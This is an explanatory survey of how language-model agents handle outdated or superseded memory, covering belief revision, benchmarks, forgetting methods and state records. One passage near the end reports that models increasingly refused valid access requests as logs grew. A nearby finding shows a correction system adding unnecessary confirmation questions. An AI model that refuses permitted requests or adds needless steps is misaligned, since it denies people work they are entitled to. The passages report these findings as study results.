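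A system that removes outdated records by similarity can also discard too much. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, an agent learns that a hotel is sold out on 10 January. The agent has to reconsider a stored claim and a booking decision because both depend on the old availability record. Another record closely resembles the outdated one but doesn't depend on it, and a system that removed everything similar would lose that record too.

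### Truth maintenance systems

Long before language models existed, researchers worked on how to update conclusions when the beliefs behind them change. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each conclusion a separate reasoning program draws. A belief is "in" if at least one of its recorded reasons consists entirely of beliefs that are in, and "out" otherwise.

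The launch example would look like this, with two conclusions added:

| Belief | Recorded reason | Before the change | After retraction | After new conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The launch is on 12 May | Manager's first message | in | out | out |
| The venue needs ten days' notice | Venue's terms | in | in | in |
| Book the venue by 2 May | 12 May launch, ten days' notice | in | out | out |
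| Pay the deposit on 1 May | 2 May deadline | in | out | out |
| The launch is on a Tuesday | 12 May launch | in | out | in |
| The launch is on 19 May | Manager's second message | – | – | in |
| Book the venue by 9 May | 19 May launch, ten days' notice | – | – | in |

The retraction goes as follows:

1. The reasoning program reads the manager's second message and withdraws the first message as a reason for believing in 12 May. The old launch date goes out.
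2. The truth maintenance system looks up every belief with 12 May among its reasons. It finds the booking deadline and the weekday. Neither has another reason, so both go out.
3. It does the same for beliefs that depend on those two, and the deposit date goes out.
4. The notice period stays in, because it never depended on the launch date.
5. The reasoning program adds 19 May and works out the new deadline. It also concludes again that the launch is on a Tuesday, because the new date is exactly a week later.

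In 1986 Johan de Kleer described a variant that labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. "Book by 2 May" would have the label {12 May launch, ten days' notice}, and "book by 9 May" would have the label {19 May launch, ten days' notice}. The system keeps both conclusions, and which one applies depends on the assumptions the reasoner currently accepts. This suits uncertain cases such as the wedding, because the agent could keep one plan in which the manager speaks and another in which someone else does.

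### The AGM theory of belief revision

The AGM theory takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It sets conditions that the result of a revision should meet, without prescribing a procedure. A reasoner's beliefs form a set K that contains all its own logical consequences, and K*φ is the set after the reasoner learns φ. Besides the rule that the reasoner must accept φ, the list in *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) includes these two:

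- Inclusion: K*φ contains nothing that does not follow from K and φ together.
- Consistency: K*φ contains no contradiction, unless φ is itself contradictory.

These rules often don't determine which belief an agent should give up. Suppose an agent believes that the launch is on 12 May and that the venue needs ten days' notice, and then learns that the booking deadline is 9 May. It can satisfy the rules by giving up either the launch date or the notice period, so it needs some ranking of its beliefs to decide between them.

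The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) distinguishes such closed sets from belief bases. A closed set treats "book by 2 May" the same as the manager's message. A belief base holds only the statements the reasoner started from, so when the reasoner drops the launch date, every conclusion that followed only from that date is dropped too.

*Updates in Answer Set Programming* recounts Katsuno and Mendelzon's 1992 argument that the AGM rules suit new information about an unchanging world but not information about changes in the world. Suppose exactly one of two doors is locked. If a guard reports that door A is locked, door B must be unlocked, as the AGM rules require. If the guard instead makes sure that door A is locked, locking it if necessary, door B could be locked or unlocked, because it may have been the locked one all along. Most cases of implicit invalidation involve a change in the world,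 so a model could follow the AGM rules perfectly and still handle these cases badly.

### What language models lack by comparison

A language model keeps no such record of reasons. When an agent writes "book the venue by 2 May", nothing in its key-value cache explicitly marks that sentence as dependent on the launch date, and no mechanism triggers a review of it when the date changes. The model has to infer the connection from the text, and often does so only when someone asks.

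Chao and colleagues found signs of this in two Qwen3.5 models. When processing the question, the models attended clearly more to the old and new sessions than to neighbouring, unrelated ones. When processing the new session, their attention to the old one was close to that baseline, so there was little evidence that they reconciled the two while reading. Attention weights are only indirect evidence, but the result fits the box experiments, in which models mostly worked out the current state when asked.

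Language models can read an ordinary sentence about a broken leg and infer that the person can't cycle, whereas the older truth maintenance systems depend on another program to supply every such connection. Some researchers therefore add a record of dependencies to a language model's memory.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm an outdated conclusion does after the fact behind it is corrected. Their agents received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored conclusions drawn from the facts. When the researchers corrected a fact but left the outdated conclusion in memory, later answers were 90.7 per cent accurate. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6 per cent.

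Most conclusions that depended on a corrected fact were still true, so they didn't need repair. With a DeepSeek model, only 682 of 2,630 were wrong after a correction. A conclusion of the form "A or B", for instance, remains true if A turns out to be false but B is true.

A system can therefore record fewer reasons, as long as those it keeps guarantee the conclusion. If A and B are both true, B alone guarantees "A or B", so the system can record only B. It then doesn't need to recheck the conclusion when A is corrected, but it checks both facts again when B is corrected. If the system instead recorded only facts whose change alone would reverse the conclusion, it would record neither A nor B, because the conclusion holds while either is true. It would then wrongly keep the conclusion even after both had become false.

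When Chae and colleagues asked a language model to note which memories supported each conclusion, it recorded only about half of the dependencies in the longest chains. The links it noted still led to 95 to 100 per cent of the outdated conclusions, compared with about two thirds for the same number of randomly chosen links. The conclusions followed yes-or-no rules the researchers supplied, so the supporting facts were easier to find than they would be in an ordinary conversation.

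The benefit was less certain in Wang and colleagues' tests. When they stopped PACMI from passing changes on to dependent records, its wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. Their benchmark also supplied the dependency links, which a deployed agent would have to find for itself.

### CUPMEM and later results on STALE

CUPMEM looks for affected records as soon as new information arrives. It sorts facts about the user into ten areas, such as health, location and transport. When a fact changes, a language model predicts which other areas the change might affect, so a leg injury leads it to check transport. The model then decides whether each older record in those areas still holds, is outdated, has a replacement or has become uncertain. When the user asks a question, the system checks the question's premises against these decisions and answers from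 the records that still hold.

With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the average score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. The largest gain was in rejecting false premises, from zero to 78 per cent for same-key conflicts and 75 per cent for propagated ones. CUPMEM was much weaker at acting unprompted, scoring below Gemini 3.1 Pro on both types of conflict. It also cost about 37 cents per scenario, compared with 2 cents for LightMem. Its fixed list of areas limits the changes it can represent.

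Sun and He built StateAuditor to correct a model's answers rather than its memory. The system lets the model draft an answer, lists what has changed in the user's life and checks the draft against each change. A draft can rely on an outdated fact without stating it, as when a list of weekend ideas assumes that the user lives in Seattle but doesn't name the city. When GPT-5.5 checked only what the drafts stated, it found the outdated assumption in 88 per cent of answers to noticing questions but only 38 per cent of answers to acting questions.

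Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 39.5 per cent on STALE when it answered from retrieved excerpts and 73.6 per cent with StateAuditor. On the acting questions, the full StateAuditor system scored 80.5 per cent for same-key conflicts and 75.5 per cent for propagated ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original STALE results because the model, the text it received and the judge were different. Another version reached 87.9 per cent, but it processed all three questions together, which the original test does not allow.

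*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only the propagated conflicts and changed the task so that an agent returns to a team after an absence. Its method then checks which of the agent's memories still hold.

| Model | Best comparison method (%) | TRACE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.0 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.9 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 88.8 |

On a smaller set of scenarios with a Qwen model, CUPMEM scored 80.6 per cent and TRACE 58.9 per cent, though CUPMEM used four times as many tokens. CUPMEM answered 75 per cent of the acting questions correctly, compared with 43 per cent on propagated conflicts in the original study. Its earlier weakness may have come partly from GPT-4o-mini, although the change of task could also have helped. On another benchmark, where new information explicitly replaced the old, TRACE brought no consistent gain. This supports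 treating implicit invalidation as a separate problem.

### When the old fact is only probably false

Some of STALE's "outdated" facts may still be true. In one of the paper's examples, a user says they have got used to Portland's pace of life, and later reports finding a scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it into the house. The model is meant to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday, in which case it would be wrong to flatly deny that they live there.

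Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates*, examined 179 of STALE's pairs using a stricter rule, which counted a change as established only if a reader could infer it without an unstated assumption, such as that the user isn't travelling. They found that 72 pairs established a change and 89 suggested one. In the other 18, the old fact was compatible with the new message.

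These numbers overstate the problem. The rule also required both statements to concern the same key, which excludes all propagated conflicts, even clear ones like the booking deadline. Most of the labels came from a majority vote of three language models, and a human check overturned 5 of 20 randomly chosen labels. But the distinction between established and suggested changes matters for any system that deletes records. When it had to make a yes-or-no choice, Jev, a model designed for quick decisions, removed 93.1 per cent of facts with an established change and 39.2 per cent of those with only a suggested change. A more careful prompt that also included the earlier message lowered these figures to 77.8 and 15.5 per cent.

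In STALE's noticing test, the judge accepts any answer that treats the old information as "possibly NO LONGER VALID", such as "The user may have moved". A flat "no" also passes, so the test doesn't penalise overconfidence. The acting test is stricter and requires a plan that fits the new situation. STALE has no scenarios where the old fact is still true, so a system that doubted every old fact could get a perfect score for noticing.

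Sun and He tested whether StateAuditor intervenes too often, using 237 examples without a conflict. It wrongly corrected only 7 answers, but it rewrote about 80 per cent of them, mostly to ask the user to confirm something. Judges found most of these questions unnecessary.

Whether to ask depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the old fact still holds. If wrongly keeping it costs A, wrongly dropping it costs B and asking costs C, the expected costs are

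keep: (1 − p)A  drop: pB  ask: C

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the manager will still give the speech, and A, B and C are 10, 5 and 1. The expected loss is then 6 for keeping the manager on the programme, 2 for removing them and 1 for asking, so the agent should ask. If the chance were only 5 per cent, the expected loss for removing them would be 0.25, so the agent should remove them without asking. Current models often fail to ask when they should. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests agents on conflicts that the stored records can't resolve, and finds that seeking clarification is the models' main weakness.

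## Forgetting: instructions, deletion and retrieval from memory stores

Suppose the manager moves the launch to 19 May and adds, "Forget about 12 May." The word "forget" can describe three outcomes. The agent can ignore the old date, leaving it in the context window or memory store without letting it affect answers about the current launch date. It can delete the old date. Or it can lose the old date by accident, because the context window filled up or a summary left it out.

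An outdated entry can still cause a stale answer if the model doesn't ignore it completely. Deleting the entry prevents this, but the agent then can't report what it used to say, such as the original date of a rescheduled event. Accidental loss can remove current entries as well as outdated ones.

Accidental loss is also hard to notice, because a model can keep writing fluently after it has lost a fact that it needs. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models*, tested a model that kept cache entries for only 2,048 tokens, made up of the first four in the stream and the most recent ones. After 128,000 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 4 per cent higher than at the start. But when it had to recall which of four values it had read 4,096 tokens earlier, it was right 26 per cent of the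 time, about as often as by guessing, compared with at least 97 per cent for values still in the cache. Adding a search over older text raised recall at 4,096 tokens to 89 per cent.

### Telling a model to forget

Wang and Sun tested whether instructions could reduce interference in their PI-LLM streams of key-value updates. They inserted each instruction late in the stream, after most of the outdated values. One told the model to forget all previous updates to a particular key. Others told it to pay close attention to what followed, announced a new session, or asked it to estimate which part of the text mattered.

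None of these helped much. With 100 values per key, the instruction to forget raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and it made GPT-4.1-mini less accurate. With the instruction, errors clustered around the point where it appeared, and models often gave a value from just before it. Keys in the same stream without the instruction showed no such cluster. This is possibly because the instruction names the key, which puts more text matching the question next to those old values. People do better in comparable experiments, where an instruction to forget earlier items reduces interference.

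Wang and Sun found that inserting a fake exchange worked better than any instruction they tested. In it, a user asks for the current values and the assistant answers with invented ones. A new user message then introduces the remaining updates as a fresh task. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well on 150 values per key as it normally did on 30 to 45, but the earlier text still affected it considerably. The reset came 120 entries before the end, so only two or three values per key followed it, and a model that fully ignored the earlier text should have done about as well as it normally does with three. The reset also encourages the model to disregard earlier facts that are still true.

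These tests ended in May 2025, and newer models have since solved simpler overwriting tasks. The instruction added no information, because the question already asked for the latest values. Its failure therefore shows that the models had trouble suppressing old values even when told which ones to suppress.

*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses "in-context forgetting" to mean ignoring interfering information while still using the rest of the context. Its benchmark, ICF-Bench, contains about 2,000 dialogues, including some in which a user replaces an earlier preference. Models did well without interfering information but much worse with it. Models that remembered more without interference were not reliably better at forgetting, so ordinary memory tests are a poor measure of this ability. The effect of longer contexts varied between scenarios, as in the experiments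 on interference.

Question format affects which errors such a test reveals. Guo and colleagues ran ICF-Bench's preference dialogues on Qwen2.5-7B, once with multiple-choice questions and once with free answers. Accuracy was nearly the same, but old preferences accounted for 82.1 per cent of the errors in free answers and only 29.4 per cent in multiple choice. They conclude that the model still retrieves old values when options are listed, but that the options hide this. The options may also change how the model arrives at an answer. In either case, a developer relying on the multiple-choice test would have underestimated how often this model gives outdated answers in conversation, where no options are listed.

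Training can make a model better at following an instruction to forget, but the information may remain inside it. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to withhold knowledge when the prompt included an instruction to forget it. The models withheld it in up to 95 per cent of cases and kept 80 per cent of unrelated knowledge. However, the correct answer still appeared in the middle layers and remained until the last layer, where the model suppressed it. This training may be enough to prevent outdated answers, but it is weak protection for secret information.

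### Suppressing entries in the cache

A developer can also build the suppression into the network. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposes SleepGate, which periodically reviews the entries in a transformer's key-value cache:

1. It computes a signature for each entry, a vector meant to represent what the entry is about regardless of its value.
2. If a later entry has a sufficiently similar signature, SleepGate marks the earlier one as superseded.
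3. A small network uses this mark, the entry's age and other features to give the entry a retention score r between 0 and 1.
4. SleepGate adds β ln r to the entry's match score before the softmax.

The last step multiplies the entry's attention weight, before rescaling, by r to the power β. Xie set β to 5, so a score of 0.5 reduces the weight to about 3 per cent of its original value, and a score of 0.01 reduces it to almost zero. The entry stays in the cache, so the model can use it again if its score rises. SleepGate can also remove or merge entries, but Xie tested only the version that reduces their weight.

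The test used a four-layer transformer with 793,000 parameters, about 1/9,000 the size of a 7-billion-parameter model. Xie trained it from scratch on artificial sequences in which one key receives up to 30 values. Each column of the table shows percentages from 200 sequences.

| Values received by the key | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepGate, correct | 82.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 73.5 | 30.5 | 16.5 |
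| SleepGate, stale | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 23.5 | 55.5 | 62.0 |
| Ordinary cache, correct | 8.0 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The large gap between SleepGate and the ordinary cache is poor evidence that forgetting helps. The model with the ordinary cache scored only 8 per cent even when the key had a single value and there was nothing to forget, so it had barely learned to look up values. SleepGate's training also included an extra objective that directly rewarded recalling the current value, which may explain much of its lead.

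SleepGate fails once a key has received more than about ten values, and most of its errors are then stale answers. The old entries' scores were probably too high, which fits Xie's explanation that the signatures can't separate so many similar entries. If all match scores were equal, 29 old entries with scores of 0.5 would together have about 90 per cent of the current entry's weight. Xie also suggests that many old entries with scores as low as 0.01 could together outweigh the current one, but 29 of those would have only a few billionths of its weight. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a full-sized model or on ordinary text.

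### One obsolete statement among four

With a memory store, the model reads only what the search returns, so it might never see an outdated entry. Often, though, the search returns both the outdated entry and the newer one.

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark of four memory abilities. Its FactConsolidation task tests one of them, selective forgetting. The system reads a long list of numbered statements, and when two conflict, the one with the higher number is correct. For example, one statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. Single-hop questions require one such fact, while multi-hop questions, such as where the play's author was born, require several. Many of the correct answers are false in the real world, so,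 as *CMI-Mem* (2026) points out, the task measures whether a system preserves what its memory contains rather than what it knows about the world.

Poikarayil and colleagues used the single-hop questions to examine finding the current statement separately from using it. Their search ranked statements by the words they shared with the question. The researchers varied how much text the search could return. The shorter of their two lists has 455 statements, and 74 of its 100 questions are about a fact with an earlier, conflicting version. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in per cent.

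| Limit on retrieved text | Average number of statements | All questions | Questions with an obsolete statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 4 | 45 | 25.7 |
| 128 tokens | 9 | 40 | 20.3 |
| 256 tokens | 17 | 36 | 16.2 |
| 512 tokens | 34 | 32 | 12.2 |

The search found the current statement for every question at every limit. It also found every obsolete statement at the smallest limit, so accuracy fell further because larger limits added other statements to an already difficult choice. On the 26 questions without an obsolete statement, accuracy fell only from 100 to 88.5 per cent. The pattern was the same with a longer list of 2,310 statements, where accuracy fell from 69 per cent at 64 tokens to 58 per cent at 512.

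Questions with an obsolete statement might be harder for other reasons. To rule this out, Poikarayil and colleagues gave the models four statements for each of the 74 questions. One version had the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the other swapped one of the unrelated statements for the obsolete one. The prompt explained that statements with higher numbers replace those with lower numbers.

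| Model | Three unrelated statements | Two unrelated, one obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 100% | 87.8% |

All 50 wrong answers gave the obsolete value. Neither length nor a failed search can explain them, because both versions had four statements and the search always returned the current one.

Part of the effect may come from the models' training, because the obsolete value is often the true one in the real world, as with Beaumarchais. Both models answered every question correctly when that value was absent from the prompt, so training alone did not stop them from using the new value. But it may have made them more likely to use the obsolete value once it appeared in the prompt. Repeating the test with invented names would show how much of the effect comes from training. The evidence is also limited because both models come from the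 same family and the researchers had already used these questions to develop the prompt.

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested six memory systems on FactConsolidation by checking whether the correct answer appeared among the ten records retrieved. The variants with a language model got all 100 single-hop questions right on both lists, though the test never used their functions for replacing or removing facts. A store that never forgets can therefore get full marks on this measure, so a benchmark should score the final answer as well as the search. Multi-hop questions were much harder, with scores of 28 to 37 per cent on the shorter list and 17 to 19 per cent on the longer one. A search based on the question's wording often misses the second fact, and removing obsolete entries would not fix this.

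### When a memory store is worse than none

An agent that trusts an outdated record may do worse than one with no records. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues tested this in *TEPA* (2026) with a stream of 160 tasks in which a program had to choose a tool. Its memory recorded which tools had worked before. Partway through, a hidden rule changed and those tools began to fail. The table shows success rates during this reversal, averaged over 50 streams.

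| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Append-only store, which keeps every record in use | 0.210 |
| Last write wins, which replaces a record after a new success | 0.210 |
| Clearing the whole memory after failures | 0.796 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

Replacing old records with new ones didn't help, because this version recorded only successes. The outdated record kept recommending a tool that failed, so the program seldom found a new success to record. TEPA also counts failures against a record. If a record has s successes and f failures, TEPA estimates its reliability as

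q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA stops using a record when q falls below 0.3 after at least five outcomes. This rule would be very slow alone, since a record with 20 successes would need 49 failures in a row to be removed. TEPA therefore also removes a record when its recent success rate falls below 34 per cent after at least three outcomes. Without either rule, TEPA's own success rate fell to 0.211.

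Zhou and colleagues also state when a memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the probability that the search returns an outdated record and η the probability that the agent follows it. If b is the gain from the records that are still correct, the store is worse than none when

ξη > b

For example, if the search returns an outdated record 60 per cent of the time and the agent follows it half the time, the agent loses 30 percentage points. A store whose other records add only 20 points would do more harm than good.

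Scripted programs that followed the memory made the choices in this experiment, not a language model. The result therefore shows what happens when an agent trusts its records, but not how often a language model would trust them. In a second version, the scripted programs processed real files and had almost the same success rates. In a third stream, about changing user preferences, a variant of TEPA was no better overall than having no memory. It did prevent the damage caused by the append-only store, which had a success rate of 0.138 during the reversal, compared with 0.837 without memory.

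Zhou and colleagues also tested TEPA on FactConsolidation, this time with a language model answering the questions. On the shorter list, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 58.3 per cent with an append-only store and 89.0 per cent with TEPA. Last write wins also reached 89.0 per cent, because each new fact in this test is stated explicitly and can simply replace the old one. TEPA scored only 4 per cent on multi-hop questions and got nothing right on a list of 262,000 tokens. Removing superseded facts therefore solves only part of the problem of using a large store.

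### What happens when a store ignores order

A memory store with limited space can keep only some entries, and a search returns only some of those. Systems often make both selections based on each entry's content, for example its similarity to the question or its apparent importance. Guo and Guo prove that selecting by content can't work reliably when a key's value changes many times.

Their proof uses a pair of access logs like those in their experiments, which differ only in the order of the last two events on one permission. The permission has m events, where m is odd: a grant, then alternating withdrawals and renewals. One version ends with a renewal, so the correct answer is "approve", and the other ends with a withdrawal, so it is "deny". If a store keeps b of the m events and selects them without regard to their order, then the average error over the two versions is at least

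1/2 − b / (m − 1)

The minimum error applies to any reader, however capable, and is zero when the formula gives a negative number. With 33 events and room for four, the error is at least 1/2 − 4/32, or 37.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The proof for these numbers goes as follows:

1. The two versions differ only in their last two events. If the store keeps neither, its contents are the same in both, so the reader gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them. Its average error is then 50 per cent.
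2. After the first grant, there are 16 withdrawals and 16 renewals. A selection that ignores order can't favour the last withdrawal over the others, so each withdrawal has the same chance of being among the four. The same is true of the renewals.
3. If the store keeps x withdrawals and y renewals on average, it keeps the last withdrawal with probability x/16 and the last renewal with probability y/16. Since x + y is at most 4, the chance of keeping at least one of them is at most 4/16, or 25 per cent.
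4. In at least 75 per cent of cases, therefore, the reader has nothing to distinguish the versions, and half of 75 per cent is 37.5 per cent.

No selection rule of this kind can lower the limit. Guo and Guo show that a store can reach it exactly by keeping four randomly chosen withdrawals, provided the reader has the positions of the key's events. The store has a 25 per cent chance of keeping the withdrawal that was swapped, whose position reveals the version.

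The proof already lets the reader see when each kept event happened, so sorting search results by date does not remove the limit. To avoid the limit, the selection itself has to take order into account, for example by preferring later entries. The theorem also does not apply if dates or rising ticket numbers in the text reveal the order to the search, or if a model reads the whole log in order. Many keys change only a few times. With 33 events, the theorem sets no minimum error for a store with room for 16, although the store may still fail for other reasons.

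### Why keeping the latest entries can also fail

Keeping the latest entries solves the problem of the alternating permission, but it fails when some sources have more authority than others. Suppose only the company's director can set the launch date. The director sets it for 19 May, and four colleagues then write that it is 12 May. A store that keeps only the latest four messages about the launch date now holds the colleagues' four messages and has lost the director's decision.

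Guo and Guo prove this for logs in which an event takes effect only if its source ranks at least as high as the source of the record in force. They compare two logs that differ only in whether the highest-ranking source granted or withdrew permission. If enough lower-ranking events follow, a store that keeps only the latest entries has the same contents in both cases, so its average error is exactly 50 per cent. If the decisive event is equally likely to be any of 33 events on the key and the store keeps four without considering authority, the average error is still at least 1/2 − 4/66, or about 44 per cent.

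When permissions never expire, a store can avoid this by keeping the event with the highest-ranking source and, among equals, the latest. Expiry dates make this rule fail too. Suppose a senior source grants permission until day 10, and a junior source grants it without a time limit. If the junior grant came on day 5, the senior one was still in force and blocked it, so there is no permission on day 20. If the junior grant came on day 12, it took effect, and the permission is valid on day 20. A store that follows this rule and has room for only one entry per key keeps the senior grant in both cases, so its contents don't distinguish them. To decide correctly what it can discard, the store has to apply the full rules to each event as it arrives, which amounts to recording the current state.

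### Deleting an entry or marking it as no longer valid

The experiments so far seem to favour deletion. An obsolete statement can't mislead a model that never reads it. But an agent may later need the statement for something other than finding the current value.

Someone may ask what the original launch date was or how many times the launch moved. An auditor may want to know why the agent paid a deposit on 1 May, which makes sense only given the old date. The manager may write, "Let's go back to the original date." If the original date, 12 May, has been deleted from the store, the agent can't follow that instruction, even though it is clear.

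An update can also be mistaken, since the agent may have misread a message or the manager may have meant a different event. If the store deleted 12 May because of that update, it no longer has the information needed to correct the mistake.

Even when every message is correct, the software that decides which facts conflict can make mistakes. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) tested a filter that groups statements about the same fact and keeps only the latest in each group. On multi-hop questions from FactConsolidation, the filter lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 9 to 4 per cent. The model identified the two groups it needed for only 34 of the 100 questions. It usually merged different facts into one group, so the filter treated a valid statement as an older version of another. When the model handled each step of the question separately, the same kind of filter raised accuracy by 14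 percentage points. An agent that had already deleted the statements the filter discarded could not have benefited from this change.

The alternative is to keep the old entry but mark it as no longer valid. After the change of date, the store could hold these two records:

| Launch date | Source | Valid from | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Manager's first message | Step 1 | Step 3 |
| 19 May | Manager's second message | Step 3 | – |

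How well marking old records works depends on whether the model or the search acts on the marks. If the store still gives the model both the old and the new record, the model has to read the mark and follow it. In the preference dialogues of Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o followed such marks, but Qwen2.5-7B did not always. If the search leaves out marked records, the model never sees the old date when someone asks for the current one. TEPA leaves them out by moving invalid records to an archive that ordinary searches skip, and it restores them if the old conditions return.

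| Treatment of 12 May | Answering "When is the launch?" | Answering "What was the original date?" | Undoing a mistaken update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it unmarked | Old date competes | Possible | Possible |
| Keep it, with a mark for the model to read | Old date competes, but less | Possible | Possible |
| Leave it out of ordinary searches | Old date absent | Possible from the archive | Possible |
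| Delete it | Old date absent | Impossible | Someone must supply the date again |

For ordinary updates, leaving marked records out of searches has most of the benefits of deletion without its main drawback. It uses some storage, and the agent has to recognise when a question is about the past and search the archive. Like deletion, it depends on identifying the key correctly, but the agent can reverse an error.

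Deletion is still necessary when a user wants information erased, such as for privacy. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests agents on such requests, made in ordinary language during conversations that span several sessions. An agent passes only if nobody can retrieve the information through its memory or infer it from what remains. An agent that kept an archive of invalid records would fail, and one that deleted only a single record might fail too. If the agent erased the launch date of 12 May but kept the old booking deadline of 2 May and the ten-day notice period, anyone could recover the date by adding ten days to the deadline.

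## Keeping a separate record of the current state

Even when a memory store marks its outdated entries, the model usually has to work out the current state each time someone asks a question. An agent can instead work it out as each message arrives, store the result and answer from that, much as a bank stores an account's balance so that nobody has to add up every past transaction. This takes four steps:

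1. A parser turns the new message into an update with fixed fields, such as the key, the new value and the source.
2. A transition rule determines what the update changes.
3. The agent stores the result, the state record, in place of the previous one.
4. The model answers questions from the state record.

If S_t is the record after message t and e_t is the parsed update, then

S_t = F(S_{t−1}, e_t)

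where F is the transition rule. This is the belief-state update for a world without uncertainty, and engineers call a procedure of this kind a filter. As long as the parser and the rule are correct, the agent can answer any question about the present without the history.

### A worked access log

Guo and Guo tested this idea on their logs of access permissions. In these logs, the security office outranks access administration, which outranks the operations console. A grant or withdrawal has no effect if a higher-ranking office made the decision in force, but a grant stops blocking lower-ranking decisions once it expires. The table shows how a billing service's permission to write to an archive changes.

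| Event | Log line | Effect | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access administration grants access | Applied | Approve (administration) |
| 2 | The security office withdraws access | Applied | Deny (security) |
| 3 | The operations console grants access | Blocked by the higher-ranking withdrawal | Deny (security) |
| 4 | The security office reinstates access until event 6 | Applied | Approve until event 6 (security) |
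| 5 | A routine backup finishes | None | Approve until event 6 (security) |
| 6 | Another service gains access | Changes a different key | Approve until event 6 (security) |
| 7 | The billing service asks to write | The grant has expired | Deny |

A model with the record can answer at event 7 by reading one line, while a model with the log has to find four lines about this permission, disregard event 3 because of its source, and notice that the grant from event 4 has expired. The record includes the source of each decision, even though nobody asks for it, because the rule can't be applied to later events without it.

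In the full benchmark, services can also get access through a group, and some resources accept changes only during an open "change window". A service may write if

(its own grant is in force OR its group has access) AND (the resource needs no window OR the window is open)

Without expiry dates, each permission has only six states that matter: a grant from any of the three sources, a withdrawal from either of the two higher sources, or nothing that could block a later event. With 24 permissions and 48 yes-or-no facts about groups and windows, the whole state takes about 110 bits (24 × log₂ 6 + 48), however long the log is. Written out in English, the record averaged about 500 tokens after 256 events, compared with about 7,000 for the log.

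### Answering from the log or from the record

As in the experiment on interference, each log has a twin with the opposite correct answer. Here the twins differ either in the order of events or in a single field, such as the expiry of a grant. Guo and Guo report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on requests that should be approved and the accuracy on those that should be denied, so a model that denies every request scores 50 per cent.

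Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that answered without reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 72 to 86 per cent on logs of 8 or 16 events, but 48 to 55 per cent on logs of 256 events. The table shows balanced accuracy, in per cent, for these and stronger models.

| Model | 256 events: log | Record | 1,024 events: log | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 85 | – | – |
| phi-4 | 51 | 93 | – | – |
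| Qwen2.5-32B | 55 | 85 | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70 | 96 | – | – |
| QwQ-32B | 85 | 98 | 52 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 94 | 55 | 92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95 | 99 | 87 | 99 |

The models in the top three rows read a perfect record. Those in the other rows read a record that a program built from lines parsed by Qwen2.5-14B. The rows also come from partly different sets of logs, so small differences between them mean little. All the logs fitted comfortably in the models' context windows.

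As the logs grew, the models refused more often. Phi-4's refusal rate rose from 43 per cent after 8 events to 94 per cent after 256. The effect was greatest for reinstated access. After 64 events, Qwen2.5-14B refused access in 11 of 19 cases where it had been reinstated. An alarming message about a different service was enough to make the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model refuse a service with a valid grant.

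When Qwen2.5-14B received both the record and the log after 256 events, its accuracy fell from 85 to 67 per cent. An agent that adds a state record but leaves the whole history in the prompt may therefore lose much of the benefit.

### When a record starts to pay off

The log already contains everything needed for a correct answer, so a separate record helps only if the model makes more mistakes working through the log than reading the record. How long the log must be before a record helps therefore depends on the model.

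Guo and Guo define this length as the shortest log at which the record raises accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. For Qwen2.5-72B and the two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, it was 256 events or fewer. The record raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by only 4 points after 256 events and 7 after 512. After 1,024 events, it raised accuracy by 12 points in one run and 9 in another, so the length for this model is about 1,024 events.

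The type of log matters too. In a second benchmark, about whether shipments may leave a dock, GPT-OSS-120B scored 98 per cent from both the log and the record after 256 events. After 1,024 events, it scored 72 per cent from the log and 100 per cent from the record.

A record can also be hard to read. Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly 94 per cent of the time with records of fewer than eight lines, but 86 per cent of the time with records of 24 lines or more. In the shipment benchmark, phi-4 did little better than chance on expiry questions when the record listed a clearance as valid "through" a given event, because it still had to compare two numbers. When the program made the comparison and wrote that the clearance had expired, phi-4's accuracy on these questions rose from 55 to 86 per cent. The same change did not help Qwen2.5-14B.

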